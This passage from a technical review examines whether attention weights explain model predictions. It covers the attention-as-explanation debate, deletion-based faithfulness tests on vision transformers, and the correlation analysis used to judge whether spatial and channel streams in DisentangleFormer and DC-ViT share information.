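where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

They used seven text classification tasks, two question-answering collections and one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explained the predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions.

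One of the other measures was the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to each word when the attention weights stay fixed. Another was leave-one-out, the change in the output when a word is missing. They compared each with attention using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70 per cent of pairs. The table gives average values, for one class in each classification task:

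| Data | Gradient, recurrent model | Leave-one-out, recurrent model | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| News articles (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Baseball or hockey posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging model replaces the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately. Its better agreement is partly built in. With fixed attention weights, the gradient of the summed score with respect to word $t$ is

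$$\sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta \cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the averaging model, word $t$ affects only its own hidden state, so the only nonzero term in the sum contains $\alpha_t$. Word $t$ can affect every hidden state in the LSTM, so the attention weights on the other states matter too.

Most words in a text are irrelevant, and their arbitrary order could lower $\tau$. Jain and Wallace argue that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. They concede that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

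They then changed the weights while leaving the hidden states alone. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the median change was 0.006, although the original map had highlighted "waste". They also searched for adversarial weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01 in the classification tasks. For the same review, the search found weights that highlight "was" and give the same prediction of 0.01. In every data set, they found very different weights that barely changed the output for many of the texts.

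Part of the reason is that new weights have to satisfy only two equations to keep the prediction the same. If $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ is the score of word $t$, the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores, so the new weights must sum to one and leave that average unchanged. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can move without affecting the prediction. The LSTM makes large moves easier, because every hidden state can reflect the whole review and many states may have similar scores. For example, if every $s_t$ were −4.6, any set of weights would give a prediction of 0.01.

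The diabetes task was an exception, because changing the weights did change the prediction for patients whom the model classified as diabetic. This is probably because a few words are near-certain signs of the diagnosis.

### Removing words until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the narrower question of whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states by importance. They set the weights of chosen states to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and ran the final layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the states would shrink towards zero, and the final layer was never trained on such inputs.

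One can test a ranking of states by removing them from the top down until the decision flips. Suppose three states have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 1, 3 and −3, and the decision is positive when the weighted average of the remaining states is above zero. The average starts at 0.8. Removing the state with the most attention lowers it to 0.6, and the decision flips only when the second state is removed too. Removing the second state first lowers the average to −0.14, which flips the decision immediately. The attention ranking puts the wrong state first because it doesn't account for the scores, much as a heat map doesn't account for the value vectors.

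*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) repeated the test on a standard LSTM. States near the bottom of the attention ranking still significantly affected its decisions, as Serrano and Smith had observed. On question answering, however, following the attention ranking flipped the decision quickly. The paper notes that late flips are natural in paraphrase detection, where the model has to consider the whole sentence. A late flip can therefore mean either that the ranking is poor or that the task's evidence is spread out. Comparing the result with a random order and a gradient order helps distinguish the two.

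### Is attention needed at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They first trained a version of each model with the attention weights fixed to be equal. On three of the classification tasks, the ordinary model did little or no better than this version. They dropped two of those tasks, AG News and 20 Newsgroups, arguing that a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions.

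This removes the worst result in the table above, the 0.08 for 20 Newsgroups, but the general pattern remains. AG News had a fairly typical correlation, and the film reviews and anaemia records, which were kept, each averaged about 0.4.

Their second objection was that Jain and Wallace had searched for adversarial weights separately for each text, without asking whether any trained model would produce them. They therefore trained a whole adversarial model to match the original model's predictions while attending elsewhere. In Tutek and Šnajder's notation, it minimises

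$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_a, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and those of the original model $b$. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights, which runs from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards the adversary for attending to different words from the original model.

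According to a later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the trained adversaries found alternative weights, but these were closer to the originals than the ones Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter also tried the weights in a simpler classifier, a multilayer perceptron, which scored better with the original weights than with the adversarial ones. The original weights evidently contained task information that was useful outside the model that produced them. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) extended the adversarial training to question answering and sentence inference, where it failed to produce different weights.

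The trained adversary is also an imperfect test. Tutek and Šnajder object that forcing it to copy the original's predictions, including the mistakes, pushes it to learn the same patterns in the data and so to produce similar attention weights. When its weights do differ, nobody can tell whether they are misleading or a second valid explanation without already knowing the valid explanations. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2019), who trained models to put little attention on chosen words without losing accuracy. Low attention on a word is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores it, at least if the developer had a reason to hide the word's influence.

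The two sides were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that a heat map does not uniquely determine the prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that an explanation need not be unique. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal and colleagues, 2022) reviews the dispute. Ayyar and colleagues summarise Bibal and colleagues' position as being that attention may not be *the* explanation of a model's behaviour but can be *an* explanation. Captioning a heat map "the model used this region" makes the stronger claim, that attention is *the* explanation, especially if readers take it to mean only this region.

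### From one attention layer to many

Nearly all this evidence comes from models with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, so we have to consider separately whether each finding applies to a 12-layer transformer.

The weakness that Jain and Wallace blamed on the LSTM also applies to transformers. They suspected that the problem comes from computing attention over hidden states that already mix many words, then displaying the weights over the original words. A transformer's tokens are also mixed from the second layer onwards. This is consistent with Abnar and Zuidema's results on a language model, where attention matched the effect of blanking out words well in layer 1 but not in the middle layers.

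Transformers have an advantage over the LSTM because the residual connection passes each token's old vector forward. One of Tutek and Šnajder's remedies for the LSTM was to add such a connection between the word and its hidden state. But they also cite Voita and colleagues (2019), who found that transformers discard more information about the input token with each layer, although the top layers recovered some of it in models trained to fill in missing words. So the residual connection doesn't guarantee that a token in a late layer still describes its own patch.

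In ViT-Base, different attention weights can also produce the same prediction. Each query has 197 weights, and each head's value vectors have 64 numbers. New weights that leave the head's output for a query unchanged must satisfy 65 equations, 64 for the output and one to keep the sum at one. This leaves at least 132 independent directions in which the weights can change. Because softmax weights are all positive, a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid set of weights. The head's output stays the same, and so does everything computed from it, including the prediction, whichever layer the head is in.

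The count doesn't show that very different weights would work. A patch with 0.9 of the weight and a distinctive value vector may be hard to replace. The network's queries and keys also might not be able to produce the alternative weights, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's question is also unanswered here.

The finding that attention is unnecessary is the least likely to carry over to vision transformers. In the recurrent models, the LSTM mixes information from different words even when the attention weights are all equal. In a standard vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, and equal weights would give every patch the same update. In the closest experiment, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that ConViT's accuracy collapsed once ten layers had to attend by position alone. They did not retrain the model afterwards, so the drop exaggerates how much a network needs content-based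 attention. Still, the drop is hard to explain if the predictions don't depend on the weights.

### The deletion test, step by step

For images, researchers usually test faithfulness by removing patches from the input:

1. Compute the heat map for an image and give each patch one score.
2. Remove the patch with the highest score, run the model again, and record its confidence in the class.
3. Continue in descending order until no patches are left, and plot confidence against the fraction removed. If the map is faithful, this curve falls quickly.
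4. Start again with the full image and remove patches from the lowest score upwards. This curve should stay high for as long as possible.
5. Subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second.

With four patches, suppose the confidence starts at 0.9 and goes to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in descending order, and to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 in ascending order. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.275 and 0.70, so the score is the difference, 0.425. A random order scores zero on average, and reversing a map's ranking of the patches reverses the sign of its score.

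Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, used this test to compare heat-map methods on ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches). They set the 196 patches to zero one at a time, in both orders, and averaged over five random seeds. Their method, BiCAM, resembles the accumulated map from the section on producing maps, but it uses only the last eight of the 12 layers and keeps negative contributions, which count against the class.

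| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two-class | COCO, two-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.2685 | 0.1481 | 0.1805 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.3404 | 0.4030 | 0.3980 |
| AGCAM (attention and gradients) | 0.3691 | 0.4270 | 0.4141 |
| BiCAM | 0.3824 | 0.4626 | 0.4410 |

Rollout scores well above zero, so attention weights contain some information about which patches matter, even without gradients. Rollout reaches 70 per cent of BiCAM's score on ImageNet, where most photographs have one main object, but only 32 per cent on VOC, a collection of scenes with labelled objects.

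About four fifths of the VOC gap between rollout and BiCAM comes from removing the highest-scoring patches first, where the area under the curve is 0.7142 for rollout and 0.4686 for BiCAM. This is expected because rollout produces the same map for every class. If it highlights both a dog and a car, removing the car's patches wastes steps when the test measures confidence in "dog". Rollout's low score therefore reflects the use of a class-independent map in a class-specific test, as well as any fault in the attention weights.

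In Su and Luo's tests of different settings on VOC, faithfulness and plausibility also diverged. They measured the map's overlap with the labelled object as intersection over union, the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The temperature $T$ divides the attention scores before softmax, so a higher $T$ makes the weights more even.

| BiCAM setting | Faithfulness | Overlap with object |
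|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, T = 1 | 0.4472 | 0.105 |
| 8 layers, T = 2 (chosen) | 0.4626 | 0.370 |
| 12 layers, T = 2 | 0.4746 | 0.284 |
| 8 layers, T = 3 | 0.4900 | 0.206 |

The most faithful setting differs from the one that outlines objects best. The model's own attention weights correspond to $T = 1$, but softening them to $T = 3$, which the model never does, raised the deletion score. This is possible because the test uses only the order of the patches. A good deletion score therefore supports the ranking in a heat map, but it doesn't show that a patch twice as bright matters twice as much.

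### When attention alone does well

Ayyar and colleagues' filtered maps provide evidence on the other side, because the basic version uses attention weights and no gradients. They scored maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with another measure that compares the two removal orders. The filtered map scored 8.05, compared with 0.02 for a random map and 1.26 for a map that marks the centre of the image. The best method, AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the whole network, scored only slightly higher, at 8.69.

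The centre map is a good control, since photographers tend to put the object in the middle. The filtered map beat it easily and also beat plain rollout, so some of rollout's weakness must come from how it combines heads rather than from the attention weights. But the filtered map barely improved on rollout on SALICON, a set of busier scenes. The area under the descending deletion curve there was 0.323 for the filtered map and 0.324 for rollout (lower is better).

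In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a new vision transformer to use the attention patterns of a pretrained one while learning its own features from scratch. Its accuracy was comparable to that of fine-tuning the pretrained network, so attention patterns can provide much of the benefit of pretraining. This result concerns the value of all the maps across the layers for training, and it does not show that one map explains one prediction.

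### What can go wrong in a deletion test

Removing a patch from a photograph means putting something in its place, and the choice affects the result. Poolpol and colleagues compared four choices on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. Three replaced patches with very dark values, very bright values, or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, kept the image intact but stopped the transformer from attending to the chosen patches, which takes them out of the computation. The table gives the area under the descending curve, where lower is better:

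| Removal order | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use the gradients of the class score to weight the model's features, and gradient attention rollout adds gradients to attention rollout. When patches were replaced with black squares, choosing them in random order worked about as well as using any of the three methods, probably because black squares are unlike anything in the training data and the model's confidence drops sharply whichever patches they cover. When patches were removed by attention masking, all three methods did clearly better than random.

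Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on what replaces the deleted regions. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap places by margins well inside the confidence intervals. The collapse under black masking is better supported, and comparison with a random deletion order reveals it. Without a random baseline, the deletion scores a paper reports could reflect the effect of the black squares.

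Their second warning is about class-specific maps. When they made the gradient methods class-agnostic by averaging the maps over all three classes, most of the advantage over attention disappeared. Gradient attention rollout's score rose from 0.336 to 0.409 (lower is better), about the same as the last layer's attention (0.407) and ordinary rollout (0.413). All three were still better than the random order (0.512). This supports the explanation of the VOC results above and suggests that plain attention is a reasonable guide to which patches matter for the model's output in general.

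The test set had only 116 scans, and the model classified 57 per cent of them correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a weak model still has a decision process to explain. They are right, but a ranking of methods on this model may not hold for a stronger one.

Redundancy is a problem whatever replaces the removed patches. If either of two patches is enough to identify a cat, removing one changes nothing, so both would look irrelevant in a test that stopped after one removal. Continuing until every patch is gone avoids that mistake, but the early part of the curve still understates the importance of those two patches. The masking experiment by Shi and colleagues showed how much missing background a model can tolerate.

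Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested whether results hold across architectures. They applied 13 explainability methods to eight networks, one convolutional and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 photographs. For one measure, faithfulness correlation, they changed 20 random subsets of 224 input features and correlated the change in the output with the total importance that the map assigned to each subset. Every average correlation fell between −0.072 and 0.085, and a test found no consistent differences between the methods (p = 0.57).

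Nishankar and colleagues call the measure noise, partly because scores for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. That alone wouldn't make the averages unreliable, because averaging over 1,000 images reduces the standard error to about 0.007. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to the next, which is better evidence of noise. The settings probably contribute, because a subset of 224 features is less than half a per cent of a 224 by 224 image, and scattered changes that small may barely affect the output. The researchers limit their conclusion to these settings.

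Rankings of methods on other measures also transferred poorly between networks. They scored localisation by checking whether a map's brightest pixel fell inside the object's bounding box. The rankings by this score had an average correlation of 0.35 between pairs of networks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on the convolutional network but 0.55 on one of the transformers, below the 0.61 they measured for a random point.

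They could compute attention rollout for only one network, ViT-B/16, because the other seven have no [CLS] token. On that network, rollout was the most stable method under small changes to the image, but its brightest pixel fell inside the box only 64 per cent of the time. This stability is weak evidence in its favour, because its maps are nearly flat and a completely flat map would never change. On a second faithfulness measure, which removes features in steps, rollout had the lowest score of the 13 methods, −0.120, whereas Su and Luo had found a clearly positive score for it on the same architecture. The two tests differ in what they remove and how, so anyone who claims that a map is faithful needs to specify which test it passed.

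### Do the maps help people?

Measuring plausibility requires evidence from people. Ayyar and colleagues compared maps with records of where viewers looked in photographs of Mexican buildings. The correlation was 0.450 for the filtered map, 0.410 for rollout and 0.417 for AttnLRP. AttnLRP had the best faithfulness score on ImageNet, but a checkerboard pattern made its maps harder to read. Agreement with human gaze is a fair measure of plausibility, but a map that matched it would score well even if the model had used something else.

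Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, measured trust instead, by asking people to predict when a bird classifier would be right or wrong. They divided 180 participants into nine groups. The results of the five groups that saw heat maps did not differ significantly from those of the group that saw no explanations. Groups that saw explanations based on concepts, or on changes that would alter the decision, did better. Despite the paper's title, the classifier was a convolutional network and the "attention" maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM, so the study is evidence about how well heat maps inform people, not about a transformer's attention weights.

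### Relevant patches can have mixed features

If a map scores well under attention masking, far outperforms a random baseline, and gives similar results on several networks, it has identified patches that the prediction depends on. Separation, however, is a claim about how the features inside the network respond to different factors, and a deletion test doesn't measure those features. It uses the map to choose the order for masking patches, then uses only the network's outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every masked image will therefore get the same score for the same map, even if they represent the image very differently.

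For example, let an object's colour be $c = 1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and its location $l = 1$ for left and $-1$ for right. One network stores the pair $(c, l)$ and another stores $(c, cl)$. The first is disentangled with respect to colour and location, but the second is not, because recolouring the object changes both numbers. Since $c \times cl = l$, the second network can still recover the location, and its final layers can give the same answer as the first network's to any question about colour or location. If both store zeros when the object's patch is missing, their outputs also match for every masked image, so no deletion test can tell them apart.

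Removing a patch also removes everything in it. If confidence in "red object on the left" falls, the test can't show whether the model lost a feature for colour, a feature for location, or one that combines them. Attention maps have a related limit. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a new network used another network's attention patterns while learning its own features, so we would have to measure those features to find out whether they separate what from where.

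## Measuring how much the spatial and channel streams share

When a network has separate spatial and channel paths, researchers can directly compare the features from each, though few papers do. Li and Ye (2025) run spatial and spectral attention in parallel in *Hyperspectral Image Classification via Transformer-based Spectral-Spatial Attention Decoupling and Adaptive Gating*. They call the two decoupled, citing the model's design and accuracy as support. DisentangleFormer, the December 2025 model from the first section, is a better test case because Liao and colleagues also measured the correlation between its two streams.

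### Two paths from one input

Liao and colleagues designed DisentangleFormer mainly for hyperspectral images. Each of its blocks runs a spatial encoder and a channel encoder on the same feature matrix. A module called the Squeezed Token Enhancer calibrates and fuses the two outputs, and a multi-scale feed-forward network adds local context.

The stated aim is low mutual information between the spatial and channel streams. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one set of features reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The paper writes the aim as $I(R_S; R_C) \le \epsilon$, where $R_S$ is the spatial features, $R_C$ is the channel features, and $\epsilon$ is small. Each stream should also preserve its information content.

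These two aims conflict. Suppose the features are rounded to finitely many values, so that the entropy $H$, the information they contain, is finite. Both streams come from the same input $X$, so together they can't contain more than $X$ does, and

$$I(R_S; R_C) = H(R_S) + H(R_C) - H(R_S, R_C) \ge H(R_S) + H(R_C) - H(X)$$

If the input contains 10 bits and each stream keeps 8 of them, the streams share at least 6. They can share little only if they discard different information, and a parallel layout allows this but does not cause it.

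As the first section showed, the channel path's learned matrices multiply along positions, so the path can also compute spatial features, such as the difference between the left and right halves of an image. Its tokens are also learned channels rather than recorded wavelengths. Low correlation between the streams would therefore not by itself show that the model separates spectral from spatial information.

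The main text contains no attention maps. Its visual evidence is classification maps, which show sharper class boundaries for the parallel model than for two serial versions, and scatter plots of the correlation between the streams. It refers readers to the supplement for more classification maps and the remaining training settings. In February 2026 the University of Leeds repository listed the paper as a preprint, with a promise to release the code on acceptance.

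### The first canonical correlation

Comparing the streams one channel at a time can miss what they share. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be independent quantities with variance one. One stream stores $(u+v,\ v)$ and the other stores $(u+w,\ w)$. The highest correlation between any channel of the first and any channel of the second is 0.5. But subtracting the second channel from the first gives $u$ in both streams, so these combinations of channels are perfectly correlated.

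Canonical correlation analysis finds such combinations. It searches for the projection $a$ of one stream and the projection $b$ of the other that correlate most strongly over a set of samples:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(a^\top R_S,\ b^\top R_C)$$

It can then look for a second pair of projections, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Liao and colleagues report only the first correlation. They give it for three standard scenes in which the model assigns a land-cover class to each pixel, and they compare the parallel model with two serial versions of it:

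| Arrangement | Indian Pines | Houston | Pavia University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel, then spatial | 0.9776 | 0.9974 | 0.9951 |
| Spatial, then channel | 0.9459 | 0.9302 | 0.9587 |
| Parallel | 0.9374 | 0.9325 | 0.9543 |

The parallel model's correlation of 0.9374 on Indian Pines is very high, although the paper describes the model's values as robustly low. Squaring it gives 0.88, so each of the two projections accounts for 88 per cent of the other's variance. The channel-then-spatial model's values are higher, and its corresponding figure is 96 per cent.

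If the two projections are jointly Gaussian, the correlation also determines their mutual information:

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho_1^2)$$

This gives about 1.5 bits for the parallel model and 2.2 bits for the channel-then-spatial model on Indian Pines, and 1.5 and 3.8 bits on Houston. The parallel streams are therefore less correlated than those in the worst alternative, but far from independent.

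The formula can be far off when the Gaussian assumption fails. If both projections took only two values and always agreed, their correlation would be 1 and the formula would give infinity, although two-valued quantities can share at most one bit.

A scatter plot can make the difference between the models look larger than it is. The spread of the points around the best-fitting line is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho_1^2}$, which on Houston is 0.36 for the parallel model and 0.07 for the channel-then-spatial one. The parallel model's points are therefore spread five times as widely and look like a cloud rather than a line, even though both models show strong dependence.

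The table also weakens the case that parallel processing lowers the correlation. The spatial-then-channel model is serial, yet its correlations differ from the parallel model's by less than 0.01 in every scene, and its correlation on Houston is slightly lower. Nearly all the reduction comes from not putting the channel path first. The table gives one value per model and scene, with no spread over training runs, so the small remaining differences could be due to the random seed.

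### What one correlation leaves out

The first canonical correlation compares one direction in each stream, and those directions may account for little of the streams' variance. Rescaling a channel doesn't change the correlation, so a shared feature that makes up a thousandth of a stream's variance counts as much as one that makes up most of it. If both streams stored the overall brightness of the image in one low-variance channel and had nothing else in common, $\rho_1$ would still be 1. The 88 per cent above is therefore the variance shared between one projection of each stream, and the streams as a whole may overlap much less.

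They may also overlap much more, because of the remaining pairs. For jointly Gaussian streams, the total mutual information is the sum over all pairs:

$$I(R_S; R_C) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1-\rho_i^2)$$

In a model where one pair has a correlation of 0.9776 and the rest have zero, the spatial and channel streams share 2.2 bits of information. In a model with ten pairs at 0.9374, they share 15.2 bits, almost seven times as much, even though the first correlation is lower. Showing all the correlations would take one small plot per scene.

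Canonical correlation also misses purely nonlinear dependence. The previous section used an object with colour $c = \pm 1$ and location $l = \pm 1$. If the four combinations are equally common, and one stream stores $(c, l)$ while the other stores the product $cl$, then every canonical correlation is zero, even though the first stream completely determines the second.

Sample size pushes in the opposite direction. The method searches for the best pair of projections, and with many channels and few samples it will find a good pair in pure noise. For two independent Gaussian streams with $p$ channels each and $n$ independent samples, where $p$ is less than half of $n$, the first correlation comes out near

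$$2\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right)}$$

With 100 channels per stream, this is 0.20 for 10,000 samples, 0.60 for 1,000 and 0.94 for 300. The parallel model also scored about 0.94. Its correlation may still be real, but a reader needs the number of samples and channels to rule out noise. Hyperspectral pixels make the problem worse because neighbouring pixels have overlapping input windows, so a thousand adjacent pixels provide far less evidence than a thousand independent samples.

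Two checks address most of this problem. The first is to fit the projections on some pixels and compute the correlation on pixels from another part of the scene. The second is to pair each pixel's spatial features with a random pixel's channel features and repeat the analysis, which shows how much correlation the analysis finds when the true correlation is zero.

Even a perfectly estimated first correlation could not confirm the paper's claim that the streams share little, though a high one could refute it. Projecting features can lose information but not add it, so the mutual information between two projections is only a lower bound on the mutual information between the full streams.

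### Does serial order force dependence?

Liao and colleagues argue that serial designs can't reach low mutual information. If the channel path runs first and the spatial path works on its output, then $R_S = f(R_C)$. Knowing $R_C$ therefore determines $R_S$, so their mutual information equals $H(R_S)$. It can be small only if the second stage's output carries almost no information.

Suppose an input consists of a colour and a location that are independent of each other. Two parallel paths could each keep one of them and share no information. In a serial model, the second stage receives only the first stage's output, so it can extract the location only if the first stage kept it, in which case both stages contain the location.

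But the same argument applies to the spatial-then-channel model, where, by the paper's own account, $R_C$ is a function of $R_S$. Its correlations were 0.9459, 0.9302 and 0.9587, almost the same as the parallel model's. A first canonical correlation of 0.93 can evidently occur even when one stream completely determines the other, so the parallel model's similar values are no evidence that its streams are less dependent.

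Parallel streams can be completely dependent too if their paths preserve everything in $X$. Networks whose layers are at least as wide as their input commonly do this, at least for the images in a test set. If 1,000 test pixels all have different spatial vectors, each vector identifies its pixel and therefore its channel vector. Counting matches would give $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, for a trained parallel network, a serial one, or one with random weights.

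"Low mutual information" has no definite meaning for a deterministic network until an author specifies how finely to read the features or what kind of predictor may use them. Adding a small amount of noise would be enough, as would allowing only linear predictors or small networks. Each choice gives a different number, so an author should choose before comparing designs.

Ding and colleagues see the dependence between spatial and channel attention as the reason to use both. In DaViT, channel attention combines views of the whole image and passes the result to the next spatial layer, which refines it locally and gives the next channel layer better input.

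### Accuracy and correlation come apart

If lower correlation were what made the parallel model work, the less correlated designs should be more accurate. The ablations, in which Liao and colleagues change or remove one part of the model at a time, allow a rough check. These are percentages of correctly classified pixels:

| Variant | Indian Pines | Houston | Pavia University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full parallel model | 96.11 | 92.62 | 96.51 |
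| Channel, then spatial | 93.99 | 92.30 | 95.30 |
| Spatial, then channel | 94.53 | 92.05 | 95.32 |
| Two spatial paths | 93.53 | 89.06 | 95.43 |
| Two channel paths | 95.11 | 91.94 | 95.74 |
| Spatial path only | 92.21 | 90.61 | 95.99 |
| Channel path only | 94.47 | 91.15 | 94.89 |
| Ordinary feed-forward layer | 93.97 | 90.43 | 94.60 |

The full model is the most accurate in every scene, so something about the combination helps. But of the two serial models, the channel-then-spatial one has a much higher correlation on Houston (0.9974 against 0.9302) and is also slightly more accurate (92.30% against 92.05%). On Pavia the correlations are 0.9951 and 0.9587, and the accuracies differ by 0.02 percentage points. Only Indian Pines shows the expected order, with the less correlated model more accurate.

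Liao and colleagues acknowledge the Houston result, which they call "ineffective disentanglement". They conclude that minimising correlation alone is the wrong objective and that DisentangleFormer finds the best balance. The first conclusion is a fair reading, but the second is hard to test because they don't state what the best balance is. Any pattern of correlations would fit it as long as the preferred model had the best accuracy.

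The comparison with two paths of the same kind is meant to show that the streams need to process different views. The paper says that two spatial paths do worst because they learn redundant features. They have the lowest accuracy of the dual-path and serial designs on Indian Pines and Houston, but they beat both serial models on Pavia. Two channel paths beat both serial models on Indian Pines and Pavia, even though both paths process the same view. The correlation was supposed to measure redundancy, but the correlation table leaves out these two variants. The next step would be to add them, because if two spatial paths also had a correlation of 0.93, redundancy could not explain their accuracy.

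Some of the gain does not come from the streams. Replacing the multi-scale feed-forward network with an ordinary one lowers the score by about two points in every scene, while arranging the streams in series instead of in parallel lowers it by 0.3 to 0.6 points on Houston. The table doesn't give the spread over repeated runs, so a gap of 0.3 may not be reliable.

The single-path rows suggest that much of the overlap is unavoidable. On Indian Pines, the spatial path alone classifies 92.21 per cent of pixels correctly and the channel path alone 94.47, so both must be correct on at least 86 per cent. These paths were trained alone, and in the full model they might divide the work differently. But if both streams identify the class, they can't be independent, because each one's answer predicts the other's. Indian Pines has 16 classes, so two streams that identified the class perfectly could share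 up to 4 bits from this alone. Shared class information may therefore explain all of the 1.5 bits in the first canonical pair. Repeating the analysis within each class would show how much correlation remains, which is closer to what most people mean by redundancy.

The parallel design hasn't yet shown an advantage on ordinary photographs. DisentangleFormer-Tiny reached 80.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.8 per cent for DaViT-Tiny, though it used 17.8 per cent less computation. Its result came from a single run without tuning, so it is weak evidence of what the design could achieve.

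### Controlling the exchange between bands

In *DC-ViT*, Marikkar, Husain and colleagues (2026) make the opposite assumption, that some sharing is useful and the network should learn how much. Their model is for images whose input bands record different things, such as stains in microscopy or radar and optical bands from satellites. It cuts each band into patches separately, so every token belongs to one band and one position. Earlier models of this kind put all the tokens in one sequence and let them all attend to one another.

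DC-ViT computes two kinds of attention instead. In spatial attention, a token attends to other positions in its own band. In band attention, it attends to the other bands at its own position. The layer mixes the two outputs with a learned weight $\alpha$:

$$\text{output} = W_O\big(\alpha\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\text{band}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\text{spatial}}\big)$$

Only layers 4, 6 and 8 include band attention. In the other layers $\alpha$ is zero and the bands don't exchange anything.

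Marikkar and colleagues first computed the cosine similarity between the representations of different bands in the same image, once with joint attention over all tokens and once with the bands fully isolated. On WTC-11, a set of cell images, the similarity was 0.72 with joint attention and 0.49 with isolation. On So2Sat, a satellite data set, the values were 0.53 and 0.46. So joint attention makes the bands' features more alike. However, cosine similarity can miss dependence between bands. If one band's vector were always the other's rotated by 90 degrees, the cosine would be zero even though each vector determined the other. The comparison also covers only the two extremes, not DC-ViT itself.

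The more useful experiment varied where the exchange takes place. CHAMMI is a microscopy benchmark scored by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. JUMP-CP asks which chemical compound treated a cell. The last two columns give accuracy with all bands available:

| Layers with band attention | CHAMMI | JUMP-CP | So2Sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.15 | 47.72 | 64.07 |
| Three early layers | 71.06 | 68.33 | 63.66 |
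| Three middle layers | 72.07 | 70.41 | 65.98 |
| Three late layers | 71.63 | 69.39 | 64.24 |
| All | 69.49 | 71.36 | 65.24 |

Isolating the bands gives the most dissimilar features but lowers performance on JUMP-CP by almost 23 points, which is a strong argument against treating low similarity as a goal in itself. Exchange in the middle layers works best on two data sets, but exchange in every layer is about a point better on JUMP-CP.

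The learned weights $\alpha$ set the proportions of a mixture and do not measure how much a task depends on either part. All started at 0.1, and they ended on average at 0.107 for CHAMMI, 0.411 for JUMP-CP and 0.694 for So2Sat. So2Sat has the highest weight but loses only about two points without any exchange, while JUMP-CP loses ten times as much. The CHAMMI weight barely moved, but it might not have had time to, because most of the CHAMMI runs used a learning rate ten times lower than the others. A separate test gives better evidence that little mixing suits CHAMMI, with a score of 72.09 when $\alpha$ started at 0 and 69.27 when it started at 0.5.

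DC-ViT also tests serial order. With band attention in the same three layers, running spatial attention before band attention scored 69.10 on CHAMMI, 72.52 on JUMP-CP and 65.05 on So2Sat, while the parallel mixture scored 71.72, 73.26 and 65.15. When the serial version exchanged information in every layer, it reached 74.00 on JUMP-CP, higher than the parallel mixture, but fell to 65.83 on CHAMMI. The amount of information exchanged seems to matter at least as much as the order.

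DC-ViT regulates exchange between bands, whereas Liao and colleagues want to reduce what a spatial stream and a channel stream share. Each DC-ViT band keeps its full spatial layout throughout, so its features are both spatial and spectral. The evidence is therefore relevant to whether separation helps, but provides little information about whether "what" and "where" information ends up in different features.

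### Predicting one stream from the other

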